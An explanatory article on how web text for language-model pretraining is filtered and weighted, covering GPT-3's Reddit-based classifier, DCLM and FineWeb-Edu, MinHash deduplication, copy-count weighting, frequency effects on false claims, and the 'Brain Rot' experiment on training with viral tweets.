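WebText held only about 40 gigabytes of text, far too little for later models. For GPT-3, OpenAI looked for similar pages in Common Crawl, using a classifier. The general method has five steps:

1. Reddit users post links and vote on them.
2. The developer labels the pages that passed the threshold as good examples, and a random sample of the web as bad ones.
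3. A simple classifier learns a weight for each word or short phrase. Phrases that are more common in the good examples get positive weights.
4. The classifier scores a new page by adding up the weights of its phrases and converting the total into a number between 0 and 1.
5. The developer keeps the pages with high scores, whether or not any Reddit user has ever seen them.

If phrases occur independently, finding one that is six times as common in the good examples as in the bad ones multiplies the odds that a page is good by about six. A few dozen such phrases can be enough to classify the page. In this way, the votes of a few people on a few million links affect billions of pages.

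The score measures how much a page resembles the good examples, not how people would vote on it. The bad examples are ordinary web pages, not pages that people voted down, so the classifier can't learn which features earned the upvotes. It learns whatever distinguishes the upvoted pages from the rest of the web, including their subject, length and format.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, describes a version of this method in which the good examples also included Wikipedia and books. OpenAI selected pages partly at random rather than by a fixed cutoff. It drew a number for each page from a Pareto distribution, which mostly produces small values, and kept the page if the number was greater than one minus the page's score. With OpenAI's settings, the chance of keeping a page with score s works out as 1/(2 − s)⁹. A page with a score of 1 always stayed, one with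 0.9 had a 42% chance, one with 0.5 had a 2.6% chance, and one with 0 had a chance of 1 in 512. The rule let in a few unusual pages, but the filter discarded about 98.7% of the data, according to *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021).

Other developers changed which pages they used as good examples for the classifier. For the Common Crawl part of *The Pile* (2021), a widely used open dataset, the research group EleutherAI used only links upvoted on Reddit. For its first LLaMA model, Meta replaced Reddit with Wikipedia, training its classifier on pages that Wikipedia articles cite (Weber, Fu and colleagues, 2024, *RedPajama*). A citation is also a link, but editors usually add it to support a particular claim, so it is probably closer to endorsement than an upvote is.

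### Whose writing the GPT-3 filter favours

Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt GPT-3's filter from its published description and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. The articles belong to one genre, and the researchers could match each school to census data. The filter gave higher scores to articles from larger schools and from richer, more educated and more urban areas. With the other factors held constant, being in an entirely rural county rather than an entirely urban one was associated with a score about 7 percentage points lower, and a doubling of local home values with a score 1 point higher. These effects are modest, and the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

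Subject had a much larger effect. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food, and pieces about sport scored 25 points higher. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered an article's score by about 5 points, and doubling its length raised the score by 9.

The researchers then compared the filter's scores with other standards of good writing. They found no significant difference in scores between 9,900 articles from factually reliable news outlets and 7,700 from unreliable ones. With samples that large, any real difference is probably small. The scores matched quality slightly better for essays from an English-language exam, where their correlation with the examiners' marks was 0.12. By the selection formula, keeping the highest-scoring tenth of the essays would raise the average mark by about 0.2 standard deviations. The filter's scores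 depended far more on the essay question than on the mark, and essays about whether advertisements exaggerate scored much higher than the rest. Poetry and plays that had won a Pulitzer Prize scored lower than winning nonfiction, and lower even than amateur fan fiction.

The filter could not tell reliable news from unreliable news, a distinction that would matter to more developers than whether a text had won a literary prize. Upvotes are not the only cause, because Reddit links made up only a third of the good examples in the rebuilt filter. However, the high scores for election articles are consistent with the content of those links, which was largely mainstream news.

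The filter could have been useful for training despite its biases. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* tested this by training models on equal amounts of text selected by a similar filter at several levels of strictness. Gururangan and colleagues report that aggressive filtering made the models worse at the test tasks.

### Votes on answers work better than votes on links

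DCLM's classifier also uses Reddit, but differently. Half of its training examples are good ones, about 200,000 documents. They come from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers that language models wrote, and "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. According to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026), the DCLM team paired each ELI5 question with its highest-karma answers. The bad examples are random web pages that have already passed some basic filters.

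The team compared this set of good examples with more conventional ones. For each set, they kept the top 10% of pages and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on them. CORE is an average over 22 tasks, scaled so that 0 means random guessing and 100 means perfect answers. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives 25%.

| Good examples | CORE | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes and top ELI5 answers | 41.0 | 29.2 |
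| Approximation of GPT-3's mix | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| Reddit-voted links | 34.7 | 25.0 |

This is the strongest case for selection that relies partly on votes. Stricter filtering also helped, since keeping the top 10% of pages gave a CORE score of 41.0, compared with 38.7 for the top 20%. With a filter like GPT-3's, stricter filtering had done harm. The selection formula predicts this difference if the first filter's score correlates positively with usefulness and the second's correlates negatively.

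Reddit votes therefore appear in both the best and the worst rows of the table. One possible reason is that people voting on an answer are better informed than people voting on a link. The answer is on the page, so voters have probably read at least some of it and can compare it with other answers to the same question, whereas a vote on a link may be a reaction to a headline. But the whole set of good examples changed at once, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from karma, from OpenHermes or from the question-and-answer format.

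The format of the training examples probably matters a lot. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) found unexpected pages at the top of the ranking from a classifier trained in the same way as DCLM's. One explanation it offers is that news-style writing is common in the bad examples and nearly absent from the good ones. If so, DCLM's classifier may give low scores to the same news articles that GPT-3's filter favoured, although developers call both scores "quality".

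### Written standards in place of votes

Instead of using votes, a developer can write its own standard and have a language model apply it. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) introduced the best-known example, FineWeb-Edu, from the AI company Hugging Face. A language model graded a sample of pages for educational value, and a smaller classifier learned to predict those grades and scored the rest. Later projects extended this approach to dozens of languages.

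Outsiders can read a written standard and argue with it, which nobody can do with the combined tastes of thousands of anonymous voters. But one developer sets the standard, and it can leave out a lot that people value. For example, a novel or a very funny blog post may be worth training on even if it teaches nothing.

On benchmarks, the vote-based approach has so far done better in direct comparisons. *DataComp-LM* reports these CORE scores for models of 7 billion parameters, each trained on about 140 billion tokens:

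| Dataset | How pages were selected | CORE |
|---|---|---|
| RefinedWeb | Hand-written rules, no quality classifier | 36.9 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Grades for educational value | 38.7 |
| DCLM-Baseline | Resemblance to OpenHermes and top ELI5 answers | 44.1 |

With twice as many tokens, DCLM-Baseline led FineWeb-Edu by 48.9 to 41.9. The DCLM team ran these tests itself, and the datasets differ in how their makers extracted text and removed duplicates, so the classifiers may not account for the whole gap. A smaller experiment varied only the filter. Filtering pages by asking a language model whether each one was helpful raised the CORE score from 27.5 to 28.6, while DCLM's classifier raised it to 30.2.

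These gains are in test scores, which are also a proxy. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) optimizes for test scores directly by selecting the web pages that most resemble benchmark questions. Badoni and colleagues report substantial gains from the method. Clear answers to short questions closely resemble benchmark material, which may partly explain why ELI5 answers are such good examples. None of this measures whether people would, on reflection, want a model to learn from the pages.

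The choice of filter strongly affects which pages get in. Ostendorff compared several classifiers with the share of each site's pages that passed GneissWeb, an IBM filter. The correlation was about 0.53 for two classifiers from Nvidia's Nemotron-CC dataset and 0.29 for a fast version of FineWeb-Edu's classifier. It was −0.06 for DCLM's classifier, so that classifier's selection of sites was almost unrelated to GneissWeb's.

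### What developers use now

In Ostendorff's overview of current open pipelines, developers filter pages with hand-written rules and with classifiers that use only the text. They make almost no direct use of links after the crawl, apart from domain blocklists and seed pages taken from social platforms. Many pipelines combine several classifiers. Nemotron-CC uses three to sort pages into five quality levels, and GneissWeb uses five that specialise in different topics.

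Reddit karma still indirectly influences which pages are kept. The pipeline in *FLUX* (2026) scores each page with a DCLM classifier and with one that measures resemblance to benchmarks, and it keeps the page if either score is high enough. A page that only the DCLM classifier accepts is kept partly because it resembles answers that Reddit users voted for. The pipeline kept 26.88% of 100 billion tokens from a December 2025 crawl. Looser settings that kept up to a third of the tokens gave slightly worse models (an average of 0.501 against 0.507).

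Much less is public about the leading commercial models. Weber and colleagues wrote in 2024 that most reports on state-of-the-art models give few details, if any, about their pretraining data. OpenAI and Anthropic name Common Crawl as a source, so link centrality affects at least some of the text they start from. Outsiders can't tell from this whether the companies trained their filters using votes, a written standard or benchmark questions, or how much text the filters removed. A developer could answer most of these questions by publishing the examples or instructions it used to build its classifier, without releasing its training data. DCLM used only about 200,000 documents as good examples, while the project starts from a separate pool of 200 billion web pages.

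## How the number of copies of a text weights what a model learns

A page that passes a developer's filters can enter the training data hundreds of times, for example because other websites reprinted it or the crawler fetched it again every few weeks. Each copy gives the text more weight, even if nobody at the developer thinks it deserves more.

### Why n copies count n times

In pretraining, the model gives a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss on a document is the sum of −log(probability) over the tokens that actually came next, so good predictions produce a low loss. Training adjusts the model to reduce the total loss over the dataset. If a document d has a loss of ℓ(d) and appears n(d) times, then

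total loss = sum of n(d) × ℓ(d) over all distinct documents.

Leaving 50 copies of an article in the data gives the same total as keeping one copy and multiplying its loss by 50.

The number of copies matters most when texts disagree. Suppose that 70 copies of a sentence give 1931 as the year a bridge opened, and 30 copies of the same sentence give 1932 instead. If the model assigns probability p to 1931 and 1 − p to 1932, its total loss on the year is −70 log p − 30 log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.7. The best-fitting model therefore reproduces the proportions in the data, whichever year is right. A real model also learns from other pages about the bridge, so its answer can differ from these proportions. Extra copies have less effect once the model can predict a text almost perfectly, because the loss ℓ(d) is then close to zero.

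### Where the copies come from

*LLM360 K2* (2025), a report on an openly released model, gives several reasons why web text repeats. Templates and boilerplate may appear millions of times, people repost well-regarded articles on other sites, and Common Crawl collects the same page in different months. Only the reposts resemble shares on social media, because in both cases someone chose to pass the text on.

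Repeated crawling seems to account for many of the copies. Hugging Face had 20 trillion tokens left after removing near-copies within each Common Crawl snapshot. According to *The FineWeb Datasets*, keeping only one document per web address would have removed 71.5% of them. Some of those pages had probably changed between crawls, so not all of the removed text would have been repetition. One example from *TxT360* (Tang, Ranjan and colleagues, 2024), an open dataset that stores copy counts, is a blog post about LG televisions with 166 copies from 57 snapshots. That is about three per snapshot, so return visits by the crawler could explain a large part of the count. Common Crawl visits well-linked sites most reliably, so a copy count is partly another measure of how well linked a site is.

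Salesforce's *xGen-small Technical Report* (Nijkamp, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes separately recording how many snapshots contain a document, as a sign of longevity, and how many domains carry it, as a sign of breadth. Breadth is closer to a propagation metric, because it usually takes several site owners to put a text on several domains. Longevity may only show that one owner kept a page online. The Salesforce team treats copy counts as one signal among several. It criticises the common practice of leaving some copies in a dataset during cleaning, because this builds in a preference for frequent text that researchers can't easily test separately.

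### How MinHash finds near-copies

Comparing every pair among billions of documents would take far too long, so developers use a shortcut called MinHash. FineWeb's version has four steps:

1. Split each document into overlapping sequences of five words. The similarity s of two documents is the number of sequences they share, divided by the number of distinct sequences in the two combined.
2. Use a hash function to turn each sequence into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same words. Keep the smallest number for each document. Any sequence in the combined set is equally likely to have the smallest number, and the two documents agree only if they share that sequence. They therefore agree with probability s.
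3. Repeat this with 112 hash functions and put the results into 14 groups of eight.
4. Count two documents as near-copies if all eight numbers match in at least one group.

The chance that two documents with similarity s match is 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴. Hugging Face puts this at 56% for a similarity of 0.7, 77% for 0.75, 92% for 0.8 and 98.8% for 0.85. At 0.5 it is about 5%. The software then groups matching documents into duplicate clusters, and the developer usually keeps one document from each.

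MinHash ignores what the differences between texts mean. Changing one word in the middle of a 300-word article alters five of its 296 sequences, which leaves a similarity of about 0.97. If the word was a wrong date that a newspaper later corrected, the original and the correction will almost certainly end up in the same cluster. Datatrove, a widely used deduplication program, keeps a random member of each cluster by default, according to *Fine PT-PT Web* (Vinagre, Guerra and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a European Portuguese dataset. The error is then as likely to survive as the correction.

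### Why developers remove copies

A model that sees a text many times may learn to recite it, including any personal details it contains. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which removing duplicates reduced memorisation and privacy risks and improved model performance.

Repetition also wastes training. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* describes an experiment in which repeated documents made up 10% of the training tokens. The damage was greatest at an intermediate number of repeats. In the worst case, a model with 344 million parameters did only as well as one trained without repetition on about 67% of the computation. This is probably because a model needs little capacity to memorise a handful of texts repeated many times, while a large set repeated only a few times is almost as useful as new text. Between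 these extremes, memorising takes up much of the model's capacity and teaches it little.

Developers remove a lot of text for these reasons. The pipeline in *Olmo 3* (2025) removes exact copies, then near-copies, and finally passages that recur across documents. Removing exact copies alone eliminated 43% of the documents left at that point. Near-copies make up a larger share of the text as datasets grow. Fang and colleagues found that they made up 33% of a small version of DCLM-Baseline and 83% of a version built from 20 times as many crawl files.

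Some repetition is still worthwhile. Fang and colleagues also found that models trained on ten passes through DCLM-Baseline did better than models trained on one pass through the dataset it was filtered from, which is ten times larger. To get this result, they had to increase weight decay, a setting that discourages large parameter values. At the default setting, training for ten passes instead of one lowered the CORE score of a 12.6-billion-parameter model from 0.550 to 0.489. Doubling weight decay raised the ten-pass score to 0.523.

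### Why removing every copy can hurt

Hugging Face expected that removing copies across all snapshots would improve FineWeb further. The four extra methods it tried removed 71.5% to 85% of the remaining tokens, but none beat removing near-copies within each snapshot separately.

When a developer removes duplicates from a dataset, texts that had no copies make up a larger share of what remains. Many of these texts, such as strings of random keywords, are unique because nobody would want to repost them. Full deduplication gives this junk more influence relative to articles that other sites reprinted.

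In *FineWeb2*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to restore some of the weight that useful texts lose when their copies are removed. Their dataset covers 1,868 combinations of language and script, excluding English. For each language, they removed near-copies across all 96 snapshots but recorded how many documents had been in each cluster of near-copies. They then applied hand-written filters, which drop pages with problems such as too much repetition or too few common words. Finally, they calculated the share of documents the filters removed at each cluster size.

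In French, the filters removed a larger than average share of both the pages with no copies and the most-copied 0.1%. Moderately copied pages passed more often, so a graph of the removal rate against cluster size is U-shaped. The researchers found this shape in most of the languages they checked, although the size of the corpus often shifted it along the axis. Zyphra, an AI company, examined large clusters in other datasets and found that they usually contained things like repeated advertisements and licence agreement templates, which fits the high removal rate among heavily copied pages. One cluster in DCLM had close to a million documents.

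Having a few copies is a good sign of a page's quality, but a developer who kept only the most-copied pages would get some of the worst material, which is a case of extremal Goodhart.

Penedo and colleagues turned the curve into weights. The cluster size with the lowest removal rate gets a weight of 10, so each of its documents appears ten times in the training data. Cluster sizes with above-average removal rates get a weight of 1, and the others fall in between. Suppose the filters remove 40% of all documents but only 20% at the best cluster size. With linear interpolation, a cluster size with a 30% removal rate gets a weight of 1 + 9 × (40 − 30)/(40 − 20) = 5.5.

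The researchers had first trained separate models on documents from different ranges of cluster size, and the results closely matched the removal rates. They then tested the whole method by training a model with 1.46 billion parameters for each of nine languages, on 350 billion tokens. The weights generally raised test scores, even in languages where removing duplicates had had little effect.

### Competing ways to weight copies

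Tang and colleagues had already proposed weights for TxT360 that keep rising with the number of copies. *K2-V2* (2025) lists them as 3 for documents with 2 to 5 copies, 5 for up to 100, 8 for up to 1,000 and 10 for more. The K2-V2 team trained a model with these weights, but chose them by judgement and small experiments, and called duplication "only an indirect indicator of quality". Penedo and colleagues object that the most-copied documents, which get the highest weight, are generally worse and should appear less often.

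A made-up crawl shows how much the choice matters. It contains 1,000 pages that appear once, 50 articles that appear 20 times each, and one advertisement that appears 5,000 times, all of the same length. The table gives each group's share of the training text and assumes, for FineWeb2's method, that 20 is the best cluster size.

| Treatment | Uncopied pages | Articles | Advertisement |
|---|---|---|---|
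| Leave every copy in | 14% | 14% | 71% |
| Keep one copy of each | 95% | 5% | 0.1% |
| TxT360's weights | 79% | 20% | 0.8% |
| FineWeb2's method | 67% | 33% | 0.1% |

Both sets of weights keep the advertisement from dominating, so the dispute over very large clusters has little practical effect here. It also matters little for K2-V2's actual data, where documents with over 1,000 copies make up less than 0.01% of the mix. The weights for moderately copied text matter much more, because about 65% of the TxT360 web text in that mix comes from documents with at least one other copy.

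Vinagre and colleagues give more weight to larger clusters of near-copies in their Portuguese dataset, but cap the weight for very large clusters, which they regard as a sign of spam or boilerplate. Removing near-copies within each collection cut the dataset from 731 million documents to 148 million. The team attributes this to years of repeated crawling, particularly in collections that revisit news sites daily. A news page may therefore get a high weight simply because the archive crawled it every day.

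An experiment by Fang and colleagues helps explain why research teams disagree about heavily copied text. They cut DCLM-Baseline from 3.8 trillion tokens to 138 billion in several ways and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each smaller dataset.

| How they chose the text | CORE | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Sample whole clusters and keep all their copies | 34.1 | 25.1 |
| Remove near-copies, then sample at random | 41.7 | 28.5 |
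| Sample at random with the copies left in | 44.4 | 42.2 |
| Keep one copy of each document that had at least seven | 45.8 | 40.0 |

Random sampling works well here because it favours copied documents without repeating them much. A document with 20 copies has about a 52% chance of appearing at least once in such a small sample, against less than 4% for an uncopied one. So copy counts helped in choosing documents, but keeping all the copies hurt the results. The best result, 46.1 on CORE and 46.0 on MMLU, came from keeping one copy of each document that ranked highly on both copy count and DCLM's quality classifier.

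In this experiment, heavily copied documents were better than average, whereas in FineWeb2 they were worse. Much of the difference is probably due to when the copies were counted. Fang and colleagues counted them after DCLM's filters had removed most of the junk, while Penedo and colleagues counted them before filtering. TxT360 was also filtered first, which may be why giving documents more weight the more copies they had did no obvious harm. *LLM360 K2* reports that a simple mix based on TxT360 performed strongly compared with earlier datasets.

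Here too, "quality" means passing a filter or raising a benchmark score, not endorsement. A poem might fail a rule about punctuation at the ends of lines. Copy counts don't measure endorsement either, since a press release that 40 local news sites reprinted has the same count as an essay that 40 people reposted because they loved it.

### When a false claim has more copies than its correction

Test scores average over thousands of questions, so they can rise even as a model becomes more likely to favor a popular falsehood. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested the effect of frequency by training small models from scratch on mathematics problems with both right and wrong solutions. In some datasets, the wrong solutions to each type of problem all followed the same false rule. When half the solutions were false, the model had essentially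 no preference. When 60% were false, it preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, and when 80% were false, it did so in 90% of pairs.

Random mistakes had less influence. With one random error for every correct solution, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59% of the probability, compared with the 50% expected from copying the frequencies. With four errors for every correct solution, it gave the correct one 36%, compared with an expected 20%. Krestnikov's smaller models showed no such preference in the main dataset. Correct solutions also had a slight advantage over one consistent false rule, which altered only the first multiplication in a problem, so consistency alone doesn't determine the outcome.

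Even a model that only reproduced how often each answer appears in its training text would often be right if people made different mistakes. If 40% of pages are right and the other 60% are split evenly among six errors, the right answer is still the most common one. A rumour that spreads in one form removes this advantage, because the wrong pages all give the same answer.

Further training on false texts can also change answers that a model previously got right. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) further trained existing models on true and false versions of 52 facts, such as what hockey players hit. The texts imitated news, forums, encyclopedias and other styles. When 10% of the texts were false, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. This rose to 27–33% when half were false, and to more than 55% when at least 90% were.

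About 25–35% of the answers matched neither version. If that share was 30% throughout, false answers made up roughly 10%, 43% and 79–91% of the answers that did match one, which is close to the false share of the training text. Larger models were no safer. The largest one tested, with 7 billion parameters, had the highest rate of false answers, about 64% of all its answers. But the extra training consisted entirely of statements about these facts. In ordinary pretraining, a false claim is mixed with a vast amount of other text, some of which may contradict it indirectly.

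If models gave more weight to reliable sources, a correction in a good newspaper could outweigh many copies of a rumour. *Believe It or Not* (2025) tested part of this idea by training a model on documents that asserted invented facts. Different versions of the documents attributed the claims to well-known, credible people and institutions, to plausible fictional ones, or to nobody in particular, and the choice of source made little difference to what the model learned. The paper also mentions earlier research suggesting that models can learn during training to trust reliable-looking documents. The two findings may be compatible, because a model can only learn which sources to trust if some are wrong more often than others.

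Models favour reliable sources when conflicting texts are in the prompt, but repetition can reverse that preference. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 models on pairs of tables that disagreed about invented people, places and products. Most models preferred information from a government agency or newspaper to information from a private person or social media user. When the social media user's table appeared twice, all 13 preferred it to the government's. The repetition shifted the probabilities by an average of 30 percentage points.

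The second copy had this effect even though it came from the same user. When the researchers instead named two users above a single table, the average shift was only 6 points and the models still preferred the government source. Repeating the text mattered far more than adding supporters. Telling the models to ignore repetition usually didn't restore the original preference, though additional training reduced the bias in one model by up to 79%. These results may not carry over to pretraining, where the model doesn't see the conflicting documents side by side. None of these four experiments trained a model on a common rumour from poor sources together with a rarer correction from good ones.

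Deduplication gives some protection against rumours, but only if people copy them word for word. Suppose that 300 sites reprint a false story and 20 journalists each write their own correction. In a crawl without deduplication, 94% of the documents about it are false. Keeping one copy of each text reduces that to 5%, and TxT360's weights reduce it to 29%, because the false story gets a weight of 8 and each correction a weight of 1. If the 300 sites each reword the story, which language models now make very easy, MinHash finds no copies and the false share stays at 94% under either method.

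## What happens to models trained on viral posts

Researchers can test the effect of popularity more directly by comparing models trained on posts that drew many reactions with models trained on posts that drew few. *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (Xing, Hong and colleagues, 2025) did this with tweets. Its best-known result is that training on short, popular tweets made one model much worse at reasoning. Part of that loss seems to come from the tweets' popularity, but the experiment can't show whether spread or approval is responsible.

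### The experiment

The team started with four models that could already answer questions: Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and three smaller Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba. They continued pretraining each model on tweets. They then trained it briefly on 5,000 examples of instructions and answers, because further pretraining makes a model worse at following instructions.

The "junk" tweets had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 interactions (likes, retweets, replies and quotes combined). The control tweets had more than 100 tokens. They had at most 500 interactions in the conference submission, *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!*, and none in the revised version. The team found only about 1.22 million tokens of suitable control tweets, so they used the same amount of junk. They trained each model for three passes over its tweets.

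The main reasoning test was ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, which the models were told to think through step by step. Llama answered 57.2% correctly after training on junk, compared with 74.9% after training on control tweets in the conference version and 72.1% in the revised one. Llama was the most sensitive of the four models. In the revised version, its gap between junk and control was 14.9 points, while the gaps for the Qwen models were between 3.9 and 6.7 points.

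The team also mixed the two kinds of tweet. Llama scored 71.2% with 20% junk and 69.3% with 50% junk, which was less than 3 points below the pure control. Nearly half of the total loss came from raising the junk share from 80% to 100%. Long-context ability was more sensitive to junk. On RULER, which tests whether a model can find and combine information in a long text, the score fell from 89.7 to 80.0 when half the tweets were junk, and to 71.0 when all of them were.

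Xing and colleagues also gave the models a personality questionnaire. Llama's psychopathy score rose from 2.2 out of 100 before any training on tweets to 75.7 after training on junk. This increase is easy to overinterpret, because training on the control tweets raised the score to 39.7. An equal mixture of junk and control tweets raised it to only 29.4. None of the Qwen models scored above 13 after training on junk.

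### How much of the damage comes from popularity

Junk and control tweets differed in both length and popularity, so the team ran further comparisons that varied only one of the two. They later added two more kinds of training text, a random sample of tweets and ordinary web pages from a dataset called C4. The table combines Llama's results from both versions of the paper. The last column shows how far the model complied with harmful instructions, so lower scores are better.

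| Text used for further pretraining | ARC-Challenge, step by step | RULER | Harmful-instruction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| Ordinary web pages | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |
| Random tweets | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| Long tweets with no interactions | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| Tweets of any length with no interactions | 70.7 | 83.9 | 64.8 |
| Short tweets, popular or not | 65.2 | 73.2 | 89.8 |
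| Popular tweets of any length | 54.1 | 70.2 | 71.2 |
| Short, popular tweets | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

Xing and colleagues found that models trained on popular tweets scored 16.6 points lower on reasoning than models trained on tweets with no interactions, while models trained on short tweets scored 10 points lower than those trained on long ones. Length made a larger difference than popularity on RULER, a long-context benchmark (16.9 points versus 13.7). They conclude that popularity matters more for reasoning and length more for handling long contexts.

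These gaps exaggerate what a developer would lose by selecting popular tweets, because the alternative is usually a mixed pool rather than tweets that everyone ignored. Compared with training on random tweets, training on popular ones lowered the reasoning score by 12.7 points and the RULER score by 6.2, but it also reduced the harmful-instruction risk by 11.9 points.

The clearest estimate of popularity's effect probably comes from comparing models trained on short, popular tweets with models trained on short tweets in general. Only about 3% of tweets in the team's sample had more than 500 interactions, so the general set must consist mostly of unpopular ones. With length held roughly constant, the models trained on popular tweets scored 8 points lower on reasoning, about 2 points lower on RULER, and almost the same on safety. The reasoning test has 1,172 questions, so chance could easily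 produce a gap of 3 or 4 points, but a gap of 8 is less likely to be chance. This calculation may still understate the variation between repeated training runs.

The conference version labels the popular tweets in the popularity comparison as the control group and the ignored ones as junk, which would reverse the finding. The revised version swaps the labels. The revision is probably right, since models trained on short, popular tweets also did worse than models trained on short tweets in general.

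The training text doesn't include like counts, so a tweet's popularity can affect the model only through differences in the text, such as subject, tone or style. Automated classifiers rated the junk tweets as angrier and more negative than the controls, which fits the evidence that Twitter's algorithm favoured angry posts. But the controls were much longer, so this comparison doesn't show that popularity explains the difference in tone. Repetition is unlikely to have caused the damage, because near-copies made up 5.7% of the junk tweets and 20.6% of the controls.

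### Skipped reasoning and partial recovery

After training on junk, Llama often answered without working through the question. In one example, a teacher tells a student who is comparing hand soaps to change only the soap, and the model has to choose the reason. A good response lists what the student is keeping constant, works through what would happen if several things changed at once, and then chooses the answer about reliability. The failures the team describes include answering with only a letter, reasoning without a plan, and announcing two steps but completing only one.

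GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, sorted Llama's wrong answers by type. After training on short tweets in general, Llama gave 402 wrong answers, and about 30% of them (roughly 120) contained no reasoning. After training on short, popular tweets, it gave 501 wrong answers, and about 75% of them (roughly 375) contained no reasoning. Both sets of tweets were short, so the length of the training texts can't explain this difference.

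The team tried several ways to repair the model. When Llama criticised and revised its own answers, it made more mistakes. In the conference version of the paper, one round of criticism from GPT-4o-mini recovered only 1.1 points. In the revised version, six rounds brought the rate of skipped reasoning close to that of the original model. GPT-4o-mini, the stronger model, was also pointing out errors of fact and logic, so this improvement doesn't show that Llama's own ability was intact.

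More instruction tuning helped more on RULER than on reasoning. Increasing the number of examples from 5,000 to 50,000 gave the model 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk tweets had. The best repaired model regained about 14 of the 23 points lost on RULER, but less than 3 of the 20 lost on reasoning, which left it 17.3 points below the original. Further training on control tweets worked less well than instruction tuning.

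Xing and colleagues infer that the damage goes deeper than a change in the format of answers. They may be right, but the original model is a demanding standard for comparison, since even training on ordinary web pages lowered the reasoning score by 10.6 points. Some of the loss probably comes from training a finished model further and then giving it only a small amount of new instruction training. The same applies to safety, which worsened after training on junk, on ordinary web pages and on the team's control tweets.

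### Doubts about the tweets and the scale

According to the revised paper, the tweets date from 2021–2023 and were collected in 2023. The conference version wrongly dates the dataset to 2010, and The Decoder's *Junk data from X makes large language models lose reasoning skills* repeated the error. The dataset's files, which enryu43 (2023) published on Hugging Face as *twitter100m_tweets*, have an update history running from April to September 2023. The length of the control tweets also rules out 2010, when Twitter allowed only 140 characters, rarely enough for 100 tokens.

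The correction affects what the counts mean, because by 2021 Twitter's ranking algorithm was influencing how many people saw each tweet. A poorly written post can also become popular because an influential account posted it. Xing and colleagues give this as one reason for combining popularity with length.

The control tweets are also unusual. Even 280 characters of plain English seldom reach 100 tokens, and only 1.3% of the tweets in the sample were longer than that. Many of the controls probably contain strings of usernames, links or hashtags. Together with the high rate of near-copies, this suggests that some came from automated accounts. They are a poor substitute for the thoughtful long posts a reader might expect to see compared with junk.

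The tweets amounted to less than a ten-millionth of the text used to pretrain the largest K2-Horizon model, but they were the only text in this stage of training. In ordinary pretraining, popular tweets would be mixed with far more text of other kinds. Even in this experiment, a mixture that was one-fifth junk barely affected reasoning. Xing and colleagues state that they were not trying to simulate pretraining from scratch. Their results apply better to a developer who updates a finished model with a stream of recent social media posts.

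The size of the effect also depends on the learning rate, which controls how much each batch of text changes the model. At the default rate, the junk model scored 18.7 points below the control model on RULER. At a tenth of that rate, the gap was 4.3 points, though the model also learned less from the tweets. At ten times the default rate, even the control model fell to 40.3, and the junk model fell to 11.6.

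A larger model, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, also did worse after training on viral posts. It lost about 5 points on ARC-Challenge when it answered without step-by-step reasoning, compared with about 6 for the smaller version. The team compared the larger model only with the original, which had not been trained on tweets, so some of that loss may come from further pretraining of any kind. Training the smaller model on ordinary web pages lowered its score on the same test by 2.3 points.

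### Social media text that did little harm

Xing and colleagues also sorted tweets by content, using GPT-4o-mini to label each one as junk or high quality. They told the model to count clickbait, unsupported claims and showing off as junk, and accurate information and careful analysis as high quality. Its labels matched those of three graduate students 76% of the time.

After training on the tweets labelled high quality, Llama scored 76.6 on step-by-step reasoning and 93.8 on RULER, almost the same as before. Its reasoning score was 10 points higher than after training on ordinary web pages. Training on tweets therefore need not make a model worse at these tests, although the harmful-instruction risk rose to 83.8. Training on the tweets labelled junk lowered the reasoning score to 67.7, but a mixture with only 20% high-quality tweets restored it completely.

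In the conference version, popularity had a correlation of only 0.065 with GPT-4o-mini's junk labels, so a filter based on interactions would select very different tweets from one based on content. Training on short, popular tweets did more damage than training on the tweets GPT-4o-mini labeled junk, so a developer who relied only on a model's judgment of quality could miss whatever makes popular tweets harmful to reasoning.

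One of the Qwen models, with 4 billion parameters, improved on ARC-Challenge when tested without step-by-step reasoning. Its score rose from 44.3% to 53.4% after training on high-quality tweets, and to 51.1% after training on tweets labelled junk. It probably didn't learn much science from either set. The model normally reasons at length before it answers, and further pretraining may simply have made it better at answering immediately. With step-by-step reasoning, its score hardly changed.

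Other platforms may produce more useful text. Xing and colleagues don't extend their findings to Reddit, and they note that its threads can contain longer arguments and explanations. DCLM's success with a classifier trained partly on upvoted answers is consistent with this difference between platforms. Xing and colleagues calculate that social media and similar user-written text make up about 17% of The Pile, but that category covers much more than viral posts.

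### How to separate spread from approval

The interaction total counts likes and retweets equally. A tweet with 600 likes and 100 retweets is treated as just as popular as one with 350 of each, although the ratio of likes to retweets is 6 for the first and 1 for the second. If that ratio is a rough guide to approval among similar political tweets, as the evidence from Congress suggests, the experiment may have mixed posts that readers approved of with posts they shared despite disapproving.

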